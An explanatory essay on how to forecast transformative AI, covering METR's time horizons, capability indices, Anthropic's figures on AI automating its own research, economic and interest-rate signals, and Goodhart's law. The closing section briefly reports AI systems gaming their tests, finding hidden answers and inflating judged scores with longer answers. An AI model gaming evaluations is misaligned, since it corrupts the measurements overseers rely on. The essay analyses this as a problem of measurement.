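1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, and uses estimates for tasks without reliable human times.
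2. The AI model attempts each task several times, and METR records how often it succeeds.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. On this scale, going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from eight hours to 16.
4. METR finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and does the same for 80%.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for the curve:

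P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and β is 1. It should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. If β were 0.5, its 50% horizon would still be four hours, but its 80% horizon would fall from one hour to 15 minutes. A company that needs reliable work should care much more about this difference than someone who wants to know what AI can sometimes achieve.

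A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people METR timed were new to each problem, so their four hours correspond more closely to the work of a new hire or a freelancer than to an afternoon's work by an experienced employee.

### How much the readings can vary

The time horizon has a clear definition, but METR's estimates for the best models are very uncertain. METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The 95% confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, partly because only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

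The top of that interval is about six and a half times the bottom, an increase that takes between eight and 17 months at the growth rates METR has measured for horizons. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was even wider, at five to 66 hours. In Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, METR's David Rein stresses that METR means it when it calls a measurement "extremely noisy".

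METR can compare two models more confidently than these intervals suggest, because both attempt the same tasks. The intervals mostly describe how much an estimate might change with a different set of tasks. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

Long tasks are a particular weakness. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that 31 of the tasks should take a person eight hours or more, but METR had times from people who completed them for only five. METR calculates that 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 12 hours might take three. With errors this large, the longest estimates are likely to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the best models. One correction would lower those horizons by about 30%, but METR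 can't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

The fitted curve can also lower a model's 50% horizon when its performance improves. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks that should have been easy. If it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the fitted curve would have been steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length, reducing its 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine. Its 80% horizon would have almost doubled, to over two hours.

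A handful of tasks can matter just as much. When METR left out the tasks that anyone can read online, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model had done exceptionally well on a few of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those few. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%.

These problems affect the trend less than they affect any single reading, since horizons have grown from minutes to hours. But forecasters who want to extend the trend have to decide where it starts:

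| Trend measured since | Doubling time | Growth in one year | A 12-hour horizon one year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | About 44 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | About 83 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | Just over 200 hours |

The first two columns come from METR's January figures, and the others are calculated from them. After one year, the forecasts already range from about one to five working weeks. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 25%, so growth since 2024 was probably somewhat slower than the table indicates.

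### What a longer horizon is evidence of

The time horizon is most relevant to events that depend on long technical projects, such as AI taking over software development or much of AI research. It is less relevant to other work. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons there differ greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

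Equal increases on METR's scale may also not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems with a method that allows a task's difficulty to rise unevenly with the time it takes humans. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain part of the rapid early growth in time horizons.

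This supports a milder version of an objection that the critic Gary Marcus raised in 2025 in *The latest AI scaling graph*. Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but considers it a flawed premise to measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. One task, writing software to match payments across time zones and currencies, took experts an average of 23 hours 37 minutes. People may need that long because they have thousands of words of rules to follow, which might not be what makes the task hard for a computer. Fithian found that human time still tracks AI difficulty fairly well outside the flat stretch, so Marcus' objection justifies adjusting the scale but not discarding it.

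Poor lead time is a more serious weakness. METR publishes horizons only for public models, and often some time after their release. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released by early November. A government relying on the public chart would not have known about them.

METR protects the measure from gaming by keeping about 85% of its tasks private and checking for models that cheat. This matters because AI companies have competed to beat one another's scores, as The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes.

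METR is also starting to run out of tasks that are hard enough to test the latest models. The tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and even the expanded set has relatively few that the latest models can't complete. In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, who produced that update, conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

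### Combining tests in one index

Epoch AI deals with saturation by combining many tests in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index treats each model as having a single underlying capability, C, and each test as having a difficulty, D, and a slope, a:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates the capabilities and difficulties together from many models' scores on many tests.

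Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1. An older model scores 50% on the easy test and 5% on the hard one, while a newer model scores 95% and 50%. The formula puts the hard test 2.9 units above the easy one, and the newer model 2.9 units above the older one. If a third model then scores 95% on the hard test, it belongs 2.9 units above the newer model, even if nobody has run it on the easy test. The trend can therefore continue after the easy test is saturated, as long as some models have scores on both tests.

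Epoch's index is also less noisy, because one flawed test has less influence on the total. But its scores have no meaningful unit. GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167, and none of these numbers corresponds to anything a person could recognise at work. A 12-hour time horizon is much easier to interpret, even if people often interpret it wrongly. The index also doesn't show which abilities have improved, and neither does Hendrycks and colleagues' total score for AGI.

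The 1.9-fold acceleration that METR found at Anthropic (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) comes from the company's own version of this index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, relays two of METR's warnings about the figure. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

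The figure also depends on which models it includes. Anthropic had earlier estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR's number is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks these internal models refute the argument that there was one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the pace. He says someone looking only at public models could still make that argument.

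### One model, two scores

The same model can score differently on the same test depending on its harness, the software that passes it the task, carries out its actions and manages what it can remember. On a long puzzle, for example, a model may do badly because the harness has dropped notes the model made 50 moves earlier.

The ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness the foundation uses for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

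Both scores are valid, but for different purposes. To compare Astra with an earlier model or another company's model, a forecaster should use the 62.7% score, because the conditions match. To find out whether AI can now solve these puzzles at all, she should use the 99.9% score. It would be a mistake to compare an older model's standard score with Astra's 99.9% and attribute the whole difference to progress in the model. If a forecasting question had a threshold of 90%, the answer would depend on the harness, so the resolution criteria have to specify which one to use.

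METR had to check for the same problem when it changed its testing software in January. On identical tasks, the estimated horizon of GPT-4o fell from about nine minutes to six, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164. METR concluded that the switch explained only a small share of the changes in its published estimates, and that the new tasks and random variation explained more.

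### Clean tests and messy work

All these measures favour tasks that a computer can mark, and much of people's work can't be marked that way. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's results are therefore almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. He quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. For example, the tasks don't involve working or competing with others, and very few of them carry a heavy penalty for mistakes, whereas an engineer who deletes a customer's database can't just run the program again.

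The way companies train AI also gives reason to expect faster improvement on clean tasks. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards models for successful attempts and is easiest when a computer can check the answer. Rewarding a good choice of research direction is much harder, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good. The gap between progress on tests and progress on everything else could therefore keep growing.

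Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this is already happening. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he finds that the tasks AI can handle in real work are much shorter than the charts imply. The length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

METR accepts much of this criticism. Its researchers found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and that they performed substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when it was scored automatically. The November update tested judgment directly by asking models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse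 than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But some abilities were still improving exponentially on tasks that a computer could check.

An indicator can be useful without resembling the whole economy. Some important target events involve fairly clean tasks. A hacker knows whether she has broken into a system, and an AI researcher can often measure whether a change makes a model train faster. For these events, METR's tasks may be quite representative.

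If AI usually masters the version of a job that a computer can mark before it masters the messy version, a rising time horizon on clean tasks could even give early warning of progress on messy ones. A measure that consistently overstates what AI can do can still show that AI is improving.

This defence depends on the gap staying fairly stable, which Naam disputes. His evidence is important because it comes from real work, but four months is a short period, and company records can mislead too. If employees give harder jobs to better models, the success rate may barely change even as the models improve a great deal. A forecaster can test the defence by following both kinds of task. If judgment improves a year or two after coding does, she can use the time horizon as a leading indicator for a wide range of work. But if it barely improves while horizons on clean tasks grow from days to months,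 she should give those horizons much less weight when forecasting anything beyond software and similar fields.

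## Tracking AI's effects on research and the economy

Forecasters can measure what happens when people use AI for real work, which avoids the question of whether a test resembles that work. Transformative AI is by definition a change in the world, and faster research or higher output is already a small part of that change. These effects usually appear only when a system is cheap enough to use and people have reorganised their work around it, neither of which a test score can show.

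AI can change how an AI company works years before its effects appear in national statistics. Forecasters who want early evidence therefore look first at AI research.

### Why AI research comes first

AI companies can use a new system as soon as they have trained it, without waiting for customers or regulators. If it helps them build a better system sooner, the better system can speed up their research again.

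Suppose a company's first step of progress takes 12 months, and each step makes its research 1.5 times as fast. The next three steps take 8, 5.3 and 3.6 months, so the company completes four steps in 29 months instead of 48. But discoveries may get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If each step makes the next one 1.5 times as hard, every step still takes 12 months.

Academics interviewed by Field and colleagues were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading AI companies were. Even without such growth, automated research would come before the better AI systems it helps to create, and those systems would come before their effects on other industries. Sarma and colleagues call AI's acceleration of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid capability gains.

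### What AI companies report about their own research

Anthropic and OpenAI have published several measures of how much research AI does for them:

| Measure | Reading | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the code merged at Anthropic that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic, from its code records |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, from internal work records |
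| OpenAI's "automated research intern" | Reached in September 2026 | OpenAI, against its own definition |

Each of these can rise without AI progress getting any faster.

The figure for Claude's share of Anthropic's code comes from the company's *When AI builds itself*, and it depends on what counts as code. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code that never reaches the company's products. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier version of that claim. Even an accurate share doesn't measure how fast the work gets done. If Claude writes code that an engineer would have typed, and she spends the time saved checking it, Claude's share rises but the project finishes no sooner.

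Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. One reason is that coding is only part of the job. If AI makes a fraction p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by

1 / [(1 − p) + p / s]

Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a job that don't get faster limit how much the whole job can speed up. Engineers first used the law to work out how much a faster component could speed up a computer. If coding takes half of an engineer's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, she finishes her projects only 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast coding would only double her speed. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because human review of all the new code has become a bottleneck.

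Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code as before. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal opinion that some of his colleagues reject, argues that either AI has also sped up the rest of their work, or they now write much more code for each useful result. If AI sped up only coding, and every project still needed the same mixture of coding and other work, an engineer who used to spend half her time coding could at most double the amount of code she produced. Engineers might now test ten versions of an idea when they would once have tested two, for example, and still find good ideas about as often as before.

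### What it means for Claude to "lead"

The second measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes AL3 as the level where AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close direction, and AL4 as the level where it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above in August, and none was at AL5.

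The share of research projects that AI leads is much closer to the feedback loop than a count of lines of code. But this share can rise just because AI leads additional projects. For example, a laboratory's researchers might lead 100 projects a month, then ask AI to lead 35 minor ones that nobody had bothered with before. AI would then lead 26% of the projects, but the original 100 would be no further along.

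In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic gives them as an example of work that people wouldn't otherwise have done, so they didn't save anyone four years.

The index also depends on who rates the work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built it from records that include Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. If a newer model gives AI more credit than an older one did for the same work, the index will go up. Outsiders could check for this by having several people and several versions of the rater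 score the same records.

OpenAI's milestone, an automated research intern, is harder to interpret, partly because OpenAI chose the goal, defined it and announced the result. *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The milestone is also yes-or-no, so it may provide no new information until March 2028, OpenAI's target date for a full automated researcher.

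### How much faster people say they work

A more direct approach is to ask researchers how much AI helps them. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, whose median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. By autumn, staff using the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express.

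People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may still misjudge their own speed. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and how the questions were framed. The autumn figure comes from interviews and informal Slack polls, which are even weaker evidence.

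In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains how researchers could be 12 times as productive while their company's models improve only about twice as fast, as METR estimated for Anthropic. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its investigation.

Progress in AI comes from computing power as well as from better software. Suppose each used to contribute half. To double overall progress without faster growth in computing power, software has to contribute three times as much as before, since 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple economic model where labour and experiments matter equally,

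software progress = constant × (labour)^0.5 × (computing power for experiments)^0.5

Tripling software progress with the same computing power for experiments therefore takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and gets a range of about four to nine. She then raises her estimate to roughly ten, because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

She notes that this is surprisingly close to what the staff report. The match is interesting but fairly weak evidence, because the answer depends so much on the exponents. If labour had an exponent of 0.7, the same tripling would take less than five times as much labour. For choosing an indicator, it is more useful to know that research labour can speed up a great deal before overall progress does, so a tenfold gain in productivity shouldn't lead a forecaster to expect ten years of progress in one.

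### Anthropic's test of a twofold acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, contains another test that avoids many of these problems because it concerns the pace of progress, not the amount of work AI does. In Cotra's summary, the test requires that Anthropic observe or expect its models' capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It also requires that AI's work on research be a plausible cause of the speedup, as opposed to something like faster growth in computing power.

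This is a good target in principle because extra code and trivial projects don't count unless they lead to better models. But a precise threshold doesn't help much when nobody can measure accurately whether the company has reached it.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

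Anthropic still didn't consider the test met in September. In early November, it said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks the company has already met it.

METR's own investigation is consistent with either view. Its best estimate from benchmark scores was a 1.9-fold acceleration, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. That could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

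Working out how much of the acceleration AI caused is harder still. METR guesses, with considerable uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old rate, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times, since 80% of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7. A judge would have to decide whether AI must account for the whole doubling or only for most of it.

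### Who can check the figures

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help others go faster too, increasing the risks METR is worried about.

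Dafoe wanted indicators that judges could verify from public evidence. But the most informative evidence about automated research may be a list of the techniques that make it work, which a responsible company has good reason to keep secret, and better statistics won't solve that problem.

METR's access still provides much better evidence than the company's word alone. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. METR also criticised Anthropic, finding that the company's public August report "overall understates" the acceleration. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position might want investors to think its research is speeding up and regulators to think it isn't, so it's hard to guess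 whether it would overstate or understate the acceleration in its own figures.

Independent researchers can also run experiments, and the most useful ones test AI's judgment. People at Anthropic still choose which problems to work on, so progress in AI's judgment would remove one of the main remaining limits on automation.

Anthropic has tried to measure how well its models choose the next step in research. It deliberately picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed several Claude models the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 to the human's choice in 51% of cases. For the best model of April 2026, it was 64%. On 127 moments when the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Because the win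 rate depends so much on which moments are picked, the rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than the fact that both figures are above 50%.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a study done outside the AI companies, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish how often AI succeeds, and newer models may do better, but these cases show why a measure of completed work needs someone to judge its quality.

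AI companies could publish other figures that would be harder to inflate with unimportant work. If AI is replacing researchers, for example, a company should spend a growing share of its research budget on computing power rather than salaries. Its remaining researchers should also spend less time writing code and more time choosing projects and checking results. Neither figure would prove that progress was accelerating, but if both stayed flat while a company claimed that AI was leading more of its research, there would be reason to doubt the claim.

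Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to follow how much research AI does and how AI developers allocate computing power and oversee their AI agents. Anthropic hopes competitors will publish comparable figures. Sarma and colleagues warn that a company may not want to publish such figures alone, because doing so could help its competitors or attract regulators. They suggest sharing the data through a voluntary agreement or a government-run arrangement.

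### Adoption, output and revenue

Evidence from the wider economy is less secret but no easier to interpret. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. In late 2025, about 10% said yes when asked about using AI to produce goods or services, and about 18% when asked about using it in any business function. An accountant's office that used a chatbot to write job advertisements might answer no to the first question and yes to the second. Anyone who joined the two series would see adoption jump by 80% when the wording changed.

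Even a consistent adoption figure counts a firm that drafts one email with AI the same as a firm that has automated its whole call centre. The figure is most useful for showing whether AI is spreading beyond a few industries. Hours of AI use or AI spending per employee would better measure how much each firm relies on it.

Activity can also grow much faster than output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. The extra activity may have gone into improvements that don't show up in release counts, but a forecaster who looked only at coding would have expected a far bigger change in what people could use. The pattern was much the same at Anthropic, where code grew eightfold and progress roughly doubled.

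Revenue is more convincing in one respect, because customers have decided the product is worth paying for. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of eight times in early 2026.

This looks like acceleration, but Todd points out that neither of the two main companies has to be speeding up. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three or four times a year and Anthropic's about ten times. Suppose they start with revenues of 10 and 1, and grow by exactly 3.5 times and 10 times each year:

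| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 | |
| 1 | 35 | 10 | 45 | 4.1 times |
| 2 | 122.5 | 100 | 222.5 | 4.9 times |
| 3 | 428.75 | 1,000 | 1,428.75 | 6.4 times |

The total accelerates only because the faster-growing company makes up a growing share of it. To find out whether demand for AI is accelerating, a forecaster has to see whether Anthropic keeps growing at its old rate once it is the larger company.

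### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

If AI were about to transform the economy, several broad statistics should start to move together. The Yale economist William Nordhaus worked out which ones in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He uses "singularity" to mean a point after which improvements in computing make economic growth accelerate sharply.

His argument turns on how easily computers can replace other inputs, especially people. Economists express this as an elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard model with capital K and labour L,

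capital's income / labour's income = constant × (K / L)^((σ − 1) / σ)

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, is above 1, capital is a good enough substitute for labor that its share of income rises as it becomes more plentiful. Eventually capital does nearly all the work, and growth no longer depends on the number of people. If σ is below 1, people remain a bottleneck, and capital's share of income shrinks as it becomes cheaper.

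Suppose capital earns a third of all income, and capital per worker then rises a hundredfold. Capital's share would grow to about 56% if σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, were 1.25, but shrink to about 14% if σ were 0.8. So a small difference in how well machines substitute for people can determine whether capital's share rises or falls, and the direction it moves is evidence about whether σ is above or below 1.

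Nordhaus also looked for faster growth in productivity and wages, a rising share of computers and software in the capital stock, and a shift in people's spending towards products that computing makes cheaper. Most of the tests were negative. Productivity and wages weren't accelerating, and he found little sign of the shift in spending. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were both rising, but so slowly that extrapolating the trends put a singularity many decades away.

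These tests are useful mainly because they come from a model of how a transformation would work and specify in advance what it would look like. A rise in capital's share alone is ambiguous, because monopoly power or higher rents could also cause it. Those explanations would be much less plausible if productivity also accelerated and computers made up much more of the capital stock.

Nordhaus' results are poor evidence about the next few years, though. His data predate today's AI systems, and national averages can hide a rapid change in one small industry. A feedback loop inside a handful of AI companies could be well under way before any of his tests turned positive.

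### What interest rates might reveal

Most economic statistics describe the past. Interest rates on long-term loans are an exception, because lenders and borrowers have to think about what money will be worth in 20 or 30 years. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use this in *AGI and the EMH* to argue that financial markets weren't expecting transformative AI soon. (The EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.)

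People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill them have little reason to save either. In both cases lenders would demand more in return for waiting, so real interest rates (those that remain after inflation) should rise. Economists summarise this as

r = δ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth rate of consumption. δ measures impatience, including the chance of not being alive to spend the money, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With δ at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 2% a year implies an interest rate of 3%, while growth of 20% implies 21%. Adding a 5% yearly risk of extinction to the case with 2% growth would raise the rate from 3% to 8%.

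Real interest rates on 30-year US government bonds were below 2% when Chow and his co-authors wrote. They concluded that either the market was badly wrong or transformative AI was unlikely within about 30 years. Someone who disagreed could try to profit by borrowing cheaply or betting against long-term bonds.

This indicator has some rare strengths. The figures are public every day, large sums of money depend on them, and they move in the same direction whether the outcome is very good or very bad. Most importantly, they could move before transformative AI arrives.

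Critics doubt that markets are good at forecasting transformative AI. Few professional investors had studied AI in 2023, and a fund manager who correctly predicted its arrival in 2040 might lose her clients long before then. The profits may also be worth little, since money is useless after extinction and less valuable to people who are already rich. Chow and his co-authors can reply that people who expect transformative AI would borrow and spend now rather than wait for profits, but a great many people would have to do this to move the world's bond markets.

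Another objection is that expecting transformative AI could lower interest rates instead of raising them. A worker who expects AI to take her job has a strong reason to save more while she still earns a salary, and if enough people did the same, rates could fall. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that long-term bond yields fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard model, that would mean investors had become less optimistic about growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. It could also mean that the model leaves out something important about how people respond to AI.

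High real interest rates can also come from inflation risk, government borrowing, or a data-centre building boom that never leads to transformative AI. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of transformative AI within ten years at 10%. She thinks there is a 50% chance of seeing unusually high real rates if it is that close, and a 20% chance otherwise. Seeing high rates would raise her probability to about 22%, while seeing low rates would cut it to about 6.5%. The data are free, so rates are worth checking, but on numbers like these low rates are only mild reassurance.

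### Late evidence that is hard to fake

The usual objection to using AI's effects as indicators is that they appear too late. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity, and Anthropic expects a gap between AI's effects in its laboratory and its effects on everyone else's lives. However fast AI can think, doctors can't learn the effects of taking a drug for decades without waiting decades.

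Official productivity statistics can look worse just as a transformation begins. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains that companies adopting a major new technology spend heavily on training people and redesigning their work, but statisticians don't count most of what this creates as output. A government that waited for measured productivity to rise would lose more time.

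Revenue and national output show AI's effects later than test scores do, but they are more trustworthy. An AI company can train a model to do well on a familiar test much more easily than it can get millions of customers to pay for something useless or raise a whole country's output. A company can still inflate its revenue for a while by selling below cost, though its investors will eventually expect a return.

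Automated research could give years of warning, but companies hold most of the evidence and have reasons to distort or withhold it. National productivity is almost impossible to fake, but it might not change until after the important decisions have been made. Revenue and finished products fall between the two, and can help check companies' claims about their research. If Anthropic made two years of progress between October 2025 and October 2026, its customers should soon be able to do things they couldn't do before, and outside developers should finish more software that people want to use. If developers only produce more code, the doubled pace probably mattered less than it seemed to inside the company.

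## Whether an indicator stays informative once it becomes a target

AI companies know which figures forecasters and investors watch, and they try to improve those figures. This can break the link between an indicator and the target event. While writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart noticed that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once a government relies on it to control something. The version people now call Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

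Some measures have stayed informative despite decades as targets, so it is too pessimistic to assume that indicators generally stop being informative once they become targets. Whether an indicator stays informative depends on how people try to reach the target.

### Four ways the link can break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms. In each, people care about a goal, such as an AI system's real ability, but can see only a metric, such as its test score.

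Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. A score reflects both ability and luck, so the highest scorer tends to have been lucky as well as able. Suppose a company trains many versions of a model, and that ability and luck both follow bell curves and contribute equally to the differences in score. A version that scores 10 points above the average will, on average, be only 5 points above it in ability. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable, but *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, calls it probably the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat. A forecaster who knows how noisy a test is can discount the high scores.

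Extremal Goodhart happens when the relationship between an indicator and what it measures holds over the usual range but fails outside it. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for. A higher score on a programming test may likewise mean better programming until a model has solved all the sound problems, after which it can gain points only on the faulty ones.

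Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes the metric in a way that does not affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of models that learn from an automated judge, gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both good and long. If the judge learns to favour length as a result, the model will write longer answers that are no better.

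In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different goals exploits the indicator. According to a popular story, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. In AI, a developer might tune a model to climb a leaderboard, or a model might find the hidden answers to its own test. The 2022 study described its models as too weak to manipulate the judge deliberately, but warned that later ones might. AI systems have since started to exploit their tests.

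*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that ordinary noise isn't really what Goodhart was talking about, and that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful. The second objection matters more for choosing indicators. A company that submits a special model and a model that steals the answers are both adversarial, but testers need different precautions against each, so it helps to sort the evidence by who is gaming the indicator.

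El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage from targeting a metric depends on how often the gap between the metric and the goal is extremely large. If the gap is always modest, an exceptional score is still good evidence of exceptional ability. But if one exploit can raise a score from 20% to 100%, the highest scores may come mostly from exploits. They also distinguish a weak version of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the metric further doesn't help the goal, from a strong version, in which it harms the goal. Even the weak version is enough to ruin an indicator, because forecasters need higher scores to be evidence of greater ability.

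### What gaming costs a forecaster

Take the indicator from the earlier example, which raised a forecaster's probability that transformative AI is near from 10% to 50%. It appeared 90% of the time when transformative AI was near and 10% of the time when it wasn't. Now suppose developers learn to reach it without the underlying progress, which raises the false-alarm rate to 40%. In 1,000 situations like hers:

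- Transformative AI is near in 100, and the indicator still appears in 90 of those.
- It is not near in the other 900, but the indicator now appears in 360 of them.

The indicator appears 450 times, and transformative AI is near in only 90 of those cases. Seeing it now raises her probability to 20% instead of 50%. The likelihood ratio has fallen from 9 to 2.25, and the average information she gets about transformative AI from 0.21 bits to 0.07.

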